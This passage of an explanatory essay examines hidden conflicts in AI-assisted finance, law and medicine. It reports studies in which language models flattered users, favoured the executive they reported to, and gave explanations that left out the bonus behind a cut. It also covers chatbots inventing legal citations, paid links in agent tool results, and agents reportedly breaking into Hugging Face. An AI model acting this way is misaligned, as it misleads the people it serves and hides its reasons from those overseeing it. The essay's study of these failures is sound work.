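Training may also work in the buyer's favour. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) discusses why a general-purpose assistant might avoid acting like a commissioned seller, but cautions that apparent restraint is not proof of training's effect. An assistant that does not know enough about what the buyer needs may be right to hedge.

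### Sycophancy and the supervisor

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what someone seems to want, through flattery or too ready agreement. It fails the user much as a timid adviser does, even though it can look like excessive loyalty. An investor who is attached to a bad company needs someone to tell her that it is a bad investment. If a developer trains a model on users' ratings, and users rate agreement highly, the model can learn to agree with her instead, and she may lose savings as a result.

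A model can agree with an opinion that the user has not stated. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that standard questionnaires, which usually place leading models on the political left, partly measure how the models adapt to the kind of person they infer is asking.

Sycophancy becomes a different problem when someone other than the user bears the consequences. So and Imas tested this by asking eight models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut an investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $9.84 million in half of the trials and $9.77 million in the other half, which put the bonus at risk. Cutting a research programme that cost $75,000 a quarter, or a marketing campaign that cost $80,000, would save the bonus but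 might later hurt the company and therefore its shareholders.

Two sentences in the system prompt varied, telling the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor and was independent of the other two. Every version also told it to make objective recommendations and consider long-term value. The experiment produced 5,757 usable trials, and the researchers scored each one by the share of the budget that the model recommended cutting.

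When the forecast fell short, models reporting to the chief executive increased their cuts by 8.1 percentage points. Some extra caution may be sensible in a company that is missing its target, whoever reads the advice, so this figure alone does not show loyalty. Models reporting to the auditor increased their cuts by 4.3 points. The method known as difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

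8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 points.

So and Imas attribute this remainder to the reporting relationship. Its p-value is 0.065, which means that a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6.5% of the time if the relationship made no difference. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. The two-sided p-value is 0.129, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 8.6 points, so the main experiment is compatible with no effect.

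The study's placebo test is more persuasive. It used a $75,000 equipment purchase, which under accounting rules would not reduce that year's operating income. The forecast had no detectable effect on what the models recommended about this purchase, whoever they reported to. The models apparently responded to the target only when their advice could help meet it.

A follow-up with four models kept the chief executive as supervisor but changed who received the bonus. The shortfall increased cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the supervisor and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive. This 8-point gap (90% confidence interval 2.6 to 13.4) appeared in all four models and is the best evidence in the study that models give extra weight to the person they report to. But the increase was 13.6 points in another version that had no personal bonus, only an earnings target for the company,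 so the models may have treated the supervisor's bonus as another company goal.

A second follow-up told the models how much future value the company would lose by cutting. The gap between models reporting to the chief executive and those reporting to the auditor grew to 7.8 points, but mainly because those reporting to the auditor became more reluctant to cut when income fell short. Those reporting to the chief executive increased their cuts by only 0.9 points. The researchers excluded one model whose results ran strongly in the opposite direction, and including it reduces the gap to 4.2 points.

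In the main experiment, five of the eight models made significantly larger cuts when the chief executive's bonus was at risk, by between 9.5 and 18.8 points. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant increase. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose a mix of models that they expected to respond more and less strongly, so five out of eight is not an estimate of how common the problem is. Some of the models are also no longer current. The study did not include human advisers for comparison, and a junior analyst who reports to the chief executive might well do the same or worse.

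The researchers also tried different one-sentence additions to the system prompt. Asking the model to imagine an external review or to consider all stakeholders did not help. Asking it to identify conflicts of interest reduced the effect of the shortfall by about a quarter, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true reduction could be zero. Naming the bonus as a conflict that must not influence the recommendation reduced the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. As with the flights, a specific instruction worked better than a general one. But somebody has to know about the conflict and want to remove it, and the person who configures the system may be the one with the bonus.

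Such behaviour may come from imitation. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* covers a study of whether AI agents put status before facts or comply with harmful requests from superiors. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, suggests that models copy the power dynamics in the human conversations they learn from. If so, a model learns a general habit of deference in training, and the context determines whom it defers to.

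Shopping agents raise the same question about context. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) varies the party to whom a shopping agent is delegated. *Selective Elicitation* also cautions that a model's choice of product does not by itself measure how much the user gains or loses, a caution that applies to the sponsorship tests too.

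### What companies promise about advertising

In these experiments, sponsorship was part of the answer itself. OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would label ads and show them separately from answers, and that it would not share users' conversations with advertisers. When the ads launched in February, users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, said in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It left open the possibility of changing this policy and promised to explain its reasons if it did.

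An outside audit reported in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) supports part of OpenAI's account. It found that ChatGPT displays ads separately, below the generated response. Users can check where the ads appear, but not whether the response would have been the same without them.

Companies also have a reason not to disclose sponsorship. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which users trusted the AI less when a product they were looking for carried an ad disclosure. In the eBook experiment, labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. If both results hold, disclosure loses the company some goodwill but does little to protect the buyer.

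Researchers have also worked on putting ads inside the answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) looks for a way to do this that approximately maximises "social welfare", which it defines as the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform, leaving out users. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting models to serve ads reduced their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks, so a standard quality test would be unlikely to reveal that a model was advertising.

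A company's promise may not cover the outside tools that its assistant uses. AI agents often call such tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to other software. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible tool servers and found signs of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. The sample excluded servers that require a login. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and 65% of the ad links hid their destination. On about half of the servers that returned ads, the operators had inserted the ads themselves, without an advertising network.

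The agent's model reads these results first and selects what to pass on. Even an assistant whose developer sells no advertising could therefore recommend a product because a tool returned a paid link, without the user or developer knowing. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each paid item carry a standard marker stating who the advertiser is, why the item was selected and where the link leads. The user's software could then show this information whatever the model wrote. The tool's operator would fill in the marker, so someone would still have to check it.

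### What the exposed party could detect

A user has the best chance of detecting a deployer's instruction, even though she can't read the system prompt. She can ask for a flight, ask for a neutral comparison in a new conversation, and check the prices elsewhere. One changed answer proves little, because a model's answers vary between attempts, but a repeated preference for the more expensive ticket is a good reason to use another service. This works much less well for credence goods such as pension advice, whose quality is hard to judge even after buying them.

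A preference from training is harder to recognise because it can appear in every conversation, whatever the deployer wants. Comparing models from different developers may expose a simple case, such as two coding agents that each recommend their own maker's software. The comparison would not expose a preference the models share, and it can't show whether a recommendation reflects bias or a judgement about quality.

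Inference from context is hardest to detect when an institution uses the system to decide about someone, because that person never enters the conversation and usually sees only the reasons given afterwards. In one trial by So and Imas, the model calculated in its recorded reasoning that cutting the research programme would secure the bonus, and added that the bonus should not be the main driver. Its explanation recommended the cut because the lead chemist had left and margins were under pressure. So and Imas warn that a short explanation may leave things out without any intent to conceal them. Whether or not the omission was intentional, a shareholder who read the explanation would have found ordinary business reasons and nothing to object to.

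The deployer, or an auditor with access to its system, can look for this bias by running the same case with different supervisors and incentives and comparing the recommendations. In the main experiment, the researchers ran 40 trials for each combination of model, supervisor, forecast and investment, and the gap between chief executive and auditor was still uncertain after they pooled the trials. A claimant with one decision letter has only one result and nothing to compare it with.

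## What has AI changed for the clients of financial advisers and lawyers?

A regulator can demand evidence that clients never see, such as a company's internal analyses. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relied on such analyses when it accused the brokerage Charles Schwab of hiding a conflict of interest in its automated financial adviser. The software was much simpler than a language model, so the source of the conflict is easy to see.

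### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, invests money with little or no human involvement. The client answers questions about her age, her income, when she will need the money and how she would react if markets fell. The software turns her answers into a risk score, matches the score to a mix of funds and buys those funds. Later it rebalances, selling some of the funds that have risen to restore the original mix.

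Many of these systems build on a textbook formula. With one share fund and one safe asset, the proportion to put in shares is

(μ − r) / λσ²

where μ is the expected return on shares, r the safe return, σ the volatility of shares and λ the client's aversion to risk. Suppose the firm expects shares to earn 4 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 16%. A client with a λ of 2 gets 78% in shares, and a more cautious one with a λ of 4 gets 39%.

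People at the firm choose the numbers that go into the formula, which then leaves no room for discretion. Nobody can observe λ, so designers decide how many points a nervous answer scores. If they expect shares to earn 5 percentage points more instead of 4, the cautious client's proportion in shares rises from 39% to 49%. They also choose which funds are available, including the firm's own, and can impose limits such as a minimum holding of cash.

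An automated adviser has advantages over a human one. Two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio, and an auditor can rerun the questionnaire as often as she likes. But the client sees only the questions and the portfolio.

### Schwab's cash requirement

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios charged no advisory fee, unlike most robo-advisers, but required clients to hold pre-set amounts of cash, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022). Between March 2015 and November 2018, the cash made up between 6% and 29.4% of clients' assets, according to the SEC order cited in InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

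Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios and that the service would seek "optimal" returns. But according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same risk. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports that, according to the SEC, the company set the cash level for business reasons and to make up for not charging an advisory fee.

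A client could see how much cash she held, but not how much return she lost by holding it. Suppose she had $100,000 invested, and a portfolio with the same risk would have earned 2 percentage points more on the money Schwab kept in cash. She would lose $120 a year with 6% in cash and $588 with 29.4%. A competitor charging 0.25% would take $250, but she would see the charge. Her losses would also be hard to notice in an account that can rise or fall by thousands of dollars in a month. And if she chose her adviser by comparing fees, Schwab looked cheapest, as the self-interested AI did to clients in Erlei's experiment.

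Three Schwab subsidiaries settled the charges in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. They agreed to pay about $52 million in disgorgement and interest and a $135 million penalty, all of it to go to harmed clients. They also had to hire an independent consultant to review how they described the service. SEC examiners, who had access to documents that no client could have demanded, contributed to the investigation. Even so, the settlement came more than three years after the end of the period it covered.

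The charges concerned what Schwab had told its clients. A firm that disclosed a large cash holding and who profited from it would be in a much stronger legal position, even if few clients worked out the cost.

### The rule that the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed going beyond disclosure. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the proposal aimed to stop firms from using predictive analytics and similar technology, including AI, to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm at their expense. Advisers and brokers would have had to eliminate or "neutralize" such conflicts, and Venable's *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management* notes that industry groups thought this too broad. Under such a rule, a firm in Schwab's position would have had to set cash levels without regard to its own profit, whatever it told clients.

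The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. According to its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the Commission does not intend to finish the rule and would have to issue a new proposal if it decided to regulate in this area later.

Investment advisers still owe fiduciary duties, and brokers must still act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. The law firm Venable thinks the duty of care requires an adviser who relies on AI to understand how it works, test its assumptions and keep monitoring it. A model that favours the firm's own products raises a problem under the duty of loyalty. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, told firms in June 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Its oversight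 report for 2026 warned about AI agents that act without human approval or exceed their authority.

These duties can apply to the same conflicts as the withdrawn rule, but usually only after a client has lost money and someone has found out why. Some retirement savers have even less protection. A Labor Department rule would have made more advisers fiduciaries when they recommended moving money out of a workplace pension plan. It collapsed after the Trump administration stopped defending it in court, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*.

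### Financial advice from a general chatbot

AI has changed the work of most human advisers less than its publicity suggests. IBTimes UK cites a 2026 Schwab survey in which 63% of independent advisers used AI, mostly for tasks such as note-taking and drafting emails. Clients have gone further by consulting AI themselves. In a poll by the finance company Intuit Credit Karma, 66% of Americans who had used generative AI had asked it for financial advice, rising to 82% among millennials and Generation Z.

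The quality of that advice varies. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law and other consumer subjects. One question asked how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, although the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. Which? also marked qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so the scores are not simple error rates.

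A saver can look up the ISA limit more easily than she can recognise a badly balanced portfolio. *Biased Echoes* (2025), by Philipp Winder and colleagues, found that language models' investment advice increased risk on all five measures tested, including concentration in one country or industry and a tendency to chase recent trends. Instructions designed to correct the biases helped only partly. Such bias can arise without anyone paying for it, since a model can pick it up from what people write about popular shares. Developers have since replaced the models in both tests, so the results are better evidence of what to check for than of how often current systems fail.

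Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, thinks chatbots already know enough to replace human advisers but lack a fiduciary duty. Without personal liability, he argues, the principle of putting clients first has "no teeth". Sebastian Benthall, who co-wrote a design procedure for fiduciary AI, calls the question of responsibility "really unresolved", so IBTimes UK is too confident when it states that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini owe their users nothing.

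According to ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), the firm that deploys a system for clients owes them a fiduciary duty, but the developer currently does not. This works when a wealth manager builds an adviser on someone else's model, but it gives little help to a person who asks ChatGPT directly.

Her position is also unclear under US investment law. The Investment Advisers Act covers people in the business of giving securities advice for compensation, but excludes publishers of general periodicals. In Lowe v. SEC (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that asks about a user's age and debts before suggesting funds is less like a newsletter, but its developer could still argue that it sells a general writing and research tool, not investment advice. Schwab's clients got money back because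 their adviser was registered with the SEC, which could examine it. A chatbot user with the same complaint would probably have to start with consumer law.

### Why courts find fabricated citations

Mistakes in a court filing come to light faster than mistakes in a portfolio because the filing has readers with a reason to attack it. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) gives an example in its complaint against OpenAI. Its opponent in an earlier dispute, Graciela Dela Torre, had cited Carr v. Gateway, with the volume and page of the law report where the case supposedly appeared. Nippon's lawyers looked there and found one case about overtime pay and another about a failure to promote an employee. When they asked ChatGPT about Carr v. Gateway, it summarised the case and gave the same reference. ChatGPT would therefore have confirmed the false citation to a client who went back to it for a second opinion.

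The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of such incidents. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that it grew from 149 cases in early June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since.

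Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database misses errors that nobody caught. It also doesn't give an error rate, because it doesn't count filings that used AI without mishap, and there may be many of those. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two recent studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves. Charlotin's count must have grown partly because more people use AI, and perhaps also because judges now know what to look for.

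Lawyers make the same mistake. In Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey, which the English High Court decided in June 2025, a barrister for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers noticed when they could not find them. The barrister denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included false citations, and referred her to her regulator. In another case the court heard at the same time, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking, so the client did not get the expert judgement he had paid for.

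### Research tools and errors that survive a search

Companies that sell legal research software try to prevent invented citations through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds real documents and then writes an answer from them. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading products of this kind in 2024 and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. The figures therefore describe an earlier generation of products.

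Magesh and colleagues counted invented cases, wrong answers, and answers that cited a real source for something it did not support. A quick search shows that an invented case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it decided a different point.

A later comparison was more favourable to the software. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported overall scores of 74% to 78% for three legal research products and ChatGPT, against 69% for a group of lawyers answering the same questions. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, whose products Magesh and colleagues had tested, did not take part, so the two studies don't show whether those products have improved. Even if AI now researches as well as a typical lawyer, clients still can't tell which of its answers to distrust.

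Outside court, an opponent may never check a lawyer's work for mistakes. If a lawyer uses AI to draft a lease and the renewal clause is badly worded, the tenant may live there for years without anyone reading the clause closely. If a lawyer wrongly tells a client that she has no claim, she will probably never sue, so no judge will see the advice.

### What lawyers owe a client when they use AI

Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), from the American Bar Association, the main organisation of US lawyers, sets out how existing professional duties apply to the use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form.

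Competence requires a lawyer to understand what an AI tool can and cannot do, and to check its output as thoroughly as the task demands. A summary of her own notes may need less checking than a brief. She needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Managing lawyers have to set clear policies on AI and make sure that staff are trained and follow the policies.

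On fees, the opinion gives the example of a lawyer who takes 15 minutes to enter information into a program that drafts a pleading. She can bill for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends checking the draft, but not for the hours she would once have spent writing it. Even a fixed fee may be unreasonable if it stays the same after AI has removed most of the work.

Clients will have trouble enforcing much of this. A client knows whether his lawyer asked for consent, but he can't tell from a bill for four hours whether the lawyer worked all four. AI makes this overcharging easier because the work can take much less time than the client expects. Fixed fees remove the reason to exaggerate hours, but they also reward a lawyer who skips the checking. The opinion requires lawyers to answer truthfully if a client asks whether they used AI, and to disclose it unasked when its output will influence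 a significant decision in the case. Clients therefore have a better chance of a fair bill if they ask whether the lawyer used AI and how much time it saved.

### Conversations that prosecutors can read

People who consult a chatbot about a legal problem may create evidence against themselves. Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. He argued that he had used information from his lawyers and had prepared the reports to discuss with them, which he later did.

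In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim of privilege and considered it sufficient that Claude is not a lawyer. He also held that the exchanges were not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose them to others, including the government. He found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Heppner also lost protection for any privileged information he had typed in, as he would have if he had told any other outsider.

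Rakoff also refused protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. He held that the doctrine's purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted alone. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have counted as a professional assisting them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions the ruling leaves open, such as whether a private tool or a different privacy policy would change the result.

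Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the decision flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege too. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision. The court's reasoning about privacy policies is the easiest part to attack, because email companies also reserve the right to give messages to the authorities, yet a client does not normally lose privilege by emailing her lawyer. But Heppner was writing to Claude, not to his lawyers, so he would still have had difficulty on the first ground.

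A week before the written ruling, a federal court in Michigan took a different view in Warner, a civil case, and protected a self-represented party's use of ChatGPT as work product. If both decisions stand, someone without a lawyer may be able to keep their chatbot notes private, while someone who consults a chatbot without telling their lawyer cannot.

Rakoff also wrote that privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties, and that no such relationship could exist between a user and a platform such as Claude. He was not deciding whether Anthropic owes its users any duty, so the remark does not refute the arguments of Lange and Marks. But it does mean that a user can confide in a chatbot as she would in a lawyer without getting the loyalty or confidentiality a lawyer would owe her.

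### Is a chatbot practising law?

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up her right to bring it again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer explained that she could not. According to Nippon Life, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion that ChatGPT had drafted. The court refused to reopen the case because changing her mind about the settlement was not a valid reason. She then added Nippon Life to another lawsuit, in which she has since filed 44 motions and similar documents.

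If the insurer's account is right, her lawyer gave her correct but unwelcome advice, and ChatGPT then made her position worse by giving her the second opinion she seemed to want. However, Nippon is her opponent, and the court has not yet tested these allegations.

Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and assisting an abuse of the courts. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

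Illinois courts define legal practice broadly enough to include drafting court papers and giving legal advice. Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who had helped Dela Torre in the same way would clearly have broken the law. He also points out that Nippon relied on a statute from the 1800s about unlicensed persons, although a 1917 Illinois law barring corporations from providing legal services seems to fit OpenAI better.

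The other claims depend partly on knowledge and intent. OpenAI says that a system that predicts words can have neither. Nippon replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, as shown by how it trained the model. It also alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors them. Nippon has also cited OpenAI's report on the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

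Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, since it also praises ChatGPT for improving access to justice. These positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a book of legal forms can help people who have no lawyer without intending anything. But ChatGPT read one woman's correspondence and wrote arguments for her case, which is much closer to what a lawyer does. It is less plausible that anyone at OpenAI knew about her settlement, even if the company's software scanned her messages.

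Licensing laws are supposed to protect clients. In Robb v. Smith (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court said its restriction on unlicensed representatives protected clients from their ignorance and lack of skill. Nippon Life, Dela Torre's opponent, is using such a law to recover its own costs, and Dela Torre would get nothing if it won. A victory could also lead developers to withdraw legal help from people who can't afford a lawyer. According to Nippon Life, OpenAI amended its terms in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. This puts the responsibility on users, who may not know when a general question has become a request for advice.

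### Who can see the failure?

The table compares failures in the two professions by what a client would notice and who could find the problem.

| Failure | What the client sees | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A portfolio rule that favours the firm | The holdings and the stated fee | Regulators who can read the firm's internal analyses |
| A chatbot portfolio concentrated in one industry | The holdings | Anyone who knows to compare it with a broad index fund |
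| An invented case in a court filing | A normal-looking citation | The opponent or the judge, by searching for it |
| A real case that does not support the argument | A normal-looking citation | The opponent or the judge, by reading it |
| A faulty clause in a contract | A finished document | Often nobody until there is a dispute |
| Hours billed for work that AI did | A total on the bill | Someone with the firm's time and software records |

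AI errors are far more visible in law than in finance because courts expose them, but this does not show that lawyers make more of them. An opposing lawyer gains by finding a false citation, while nobody has the same incentive to examine a stranger's pension portfolio. The opposing lawyer is not working for the client whose lawyer made the mistake, however, so he may expose an invented case that weakens her argument but has no reason to mention a good argument that her lawyer's software missed.

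Nearly all the errors that courts catch are also failures of care. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case gains only the time saved by not checking. ZwillGen argues that process and testing can support the duty of care, but that loyalty is hard to audit from outcomes. The Schwab case supports this, because the portfolios alone did not show why they held so much cash. The SEC could make its case because Schwab had calculated what the cash would do to clients' returns and kept the results. A firm whose model had picked up a similar bias in training might have no such analysis to hand over.

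## What can a patient see of the AI used in medical care?

Suppose a woman writes to her clinic about a cough that has lasted five weeks. Software may rank her message by urgency before a nurse reads it. At the appointment, an ambient scribe, a program that listens to the conversation, writes the doctor's notes. An alert may appear on the doctor's screen, and he may ask a chatbot which drug to try. Another program may mark a spot on her chest X-ray. A language model may then draft the message that tells her the result.

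| Step | What the patient can observe | What the doctor can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | How long she waited | The order of the queue, but not which urgent messages are further down |
| Note-taking | The finished notes, if she reads them | The notes, and his own memory of the visit |
| Alerts | At most, a prescription | The text, but seldom who wrote it or why it appeared |
| Image reading | The written report | The image and the program's marks, but not the reasons for them |
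| Treatment suggestions | The doctor's recommendation | The suggestion, sometimes with sources |
| Messages | The message, sometimes with an AI label | The draft, if he reads it before it goes out |

The patient can check the notes best, because she was there. She might spot a symptom she never mentioned. She is less likely to notice if the notes make her case look more complicated than it was. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports that insurers and regulators worry that AI scribes inflate bills this way.

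### The alert that an opioid maker paid for

Alerts are among the hardest steps to check, and Practice Fusion, which supplied records software that doctors used during appointments, sold one to an opioid maker. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. It admitted asking the drug maker for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The drug maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had promised that the extra prescriptions would bring the drug maker a good return.

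The government also alleged that Practice Fusion made 13 similar arrangements with drug companies. It said the companies could choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared and sometimes write its text. Practice Fusion did not admit these claims, and no court ruled on them. According to court documents cited in MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*, the system produced more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019. Nobody has published a reliable count of the prescriptions doctors wrote because of the alerts.

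A doctor's fiduciary duty to disclose conflicts of interest could not have protected these patients, because the doctor had no conflict of his own and didn't know about the software company's. If a patient had asked whether anyone was paying the doctor to prescribe the drug, he would honestly have said no. Both doctor and patient were exposed to the drug maker's influence, which was greater the more the doctor trusted the software.

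Investigators could prove the scheme because the companies had negotiated it in writing. The settlement money went to the federal government and the states, whereas Schwab's went to its clients. Practice Fusion also had to publish documents about its conduct and have an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it, when the reviewer could still see who was paying.

US federal rules in force since January 2025 require certified health records software to give users details of the predictive tools that come with it, including who funded their development. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping this requirement for AI tools. Few doctors would stop during an appointment to look up who funded an alert, but a hospital's pharmacy committee might check.

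### When the doctor cannot tell how well a tool works

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delay in treating it can kill. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the United States, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and patients developed sepsis in 7% of them.

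Epic's sepsis model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% on this measure. The alerts could have helped most where doctors had not given antibiotics in time, but of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who were in that situation.

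Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to the hospital, as it expected customers to do. In 2022 it released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so these figures describe an old product. A second Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), helps to explain them. The original model did little better than chance when they counted only the scores it gave before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for suspected sepsis, which means it had partly been detecting the doctor's own suspicion.

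A doctor on the ward could not easily have discovered any of this. She can learn that most alerts are false by checking at the bedside. But missed cases produce no alert to check, and a score that rises just after she orders a test will look like confirmation.

Using AI may also weaken the skills doctors need to check it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres adopted it and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

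The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier. The AI-assisted examinations found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI. Since randomised trials generally find that such software raises detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. The result justifies a longer study but is a weak basis for withdrawing the software. Whatever caused the drop, a doctor who misses an adenoma will tell the patient that her bowel is clear.

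### What randomised trials have found

The best evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest.

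Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and recalled almost the same share of healthy women. They also did 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the final results, published in January 2026, counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, but the results showed that one radiologist with the software did not miss more dangerous cancers than two radiologists. The trial tested one product in one country and did not measure deaths.

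AI has also improved doctors' decisions about treatment, though mostly in tests using written cases. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors five such cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. The results don't show how the doctors would have treated patients in person.

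A Swedish woman could not have told from her results letter whether AI had made her reading better or worse. She didn't need to, because the trial had compared outcomes for tens of thousands of women in each group. Unlike one doctor's opinion of a tool, this kind of evidence can replace a patient's own monitoring, provided her hospital uses the same product in much the same way.

### Asking a chatbot instead

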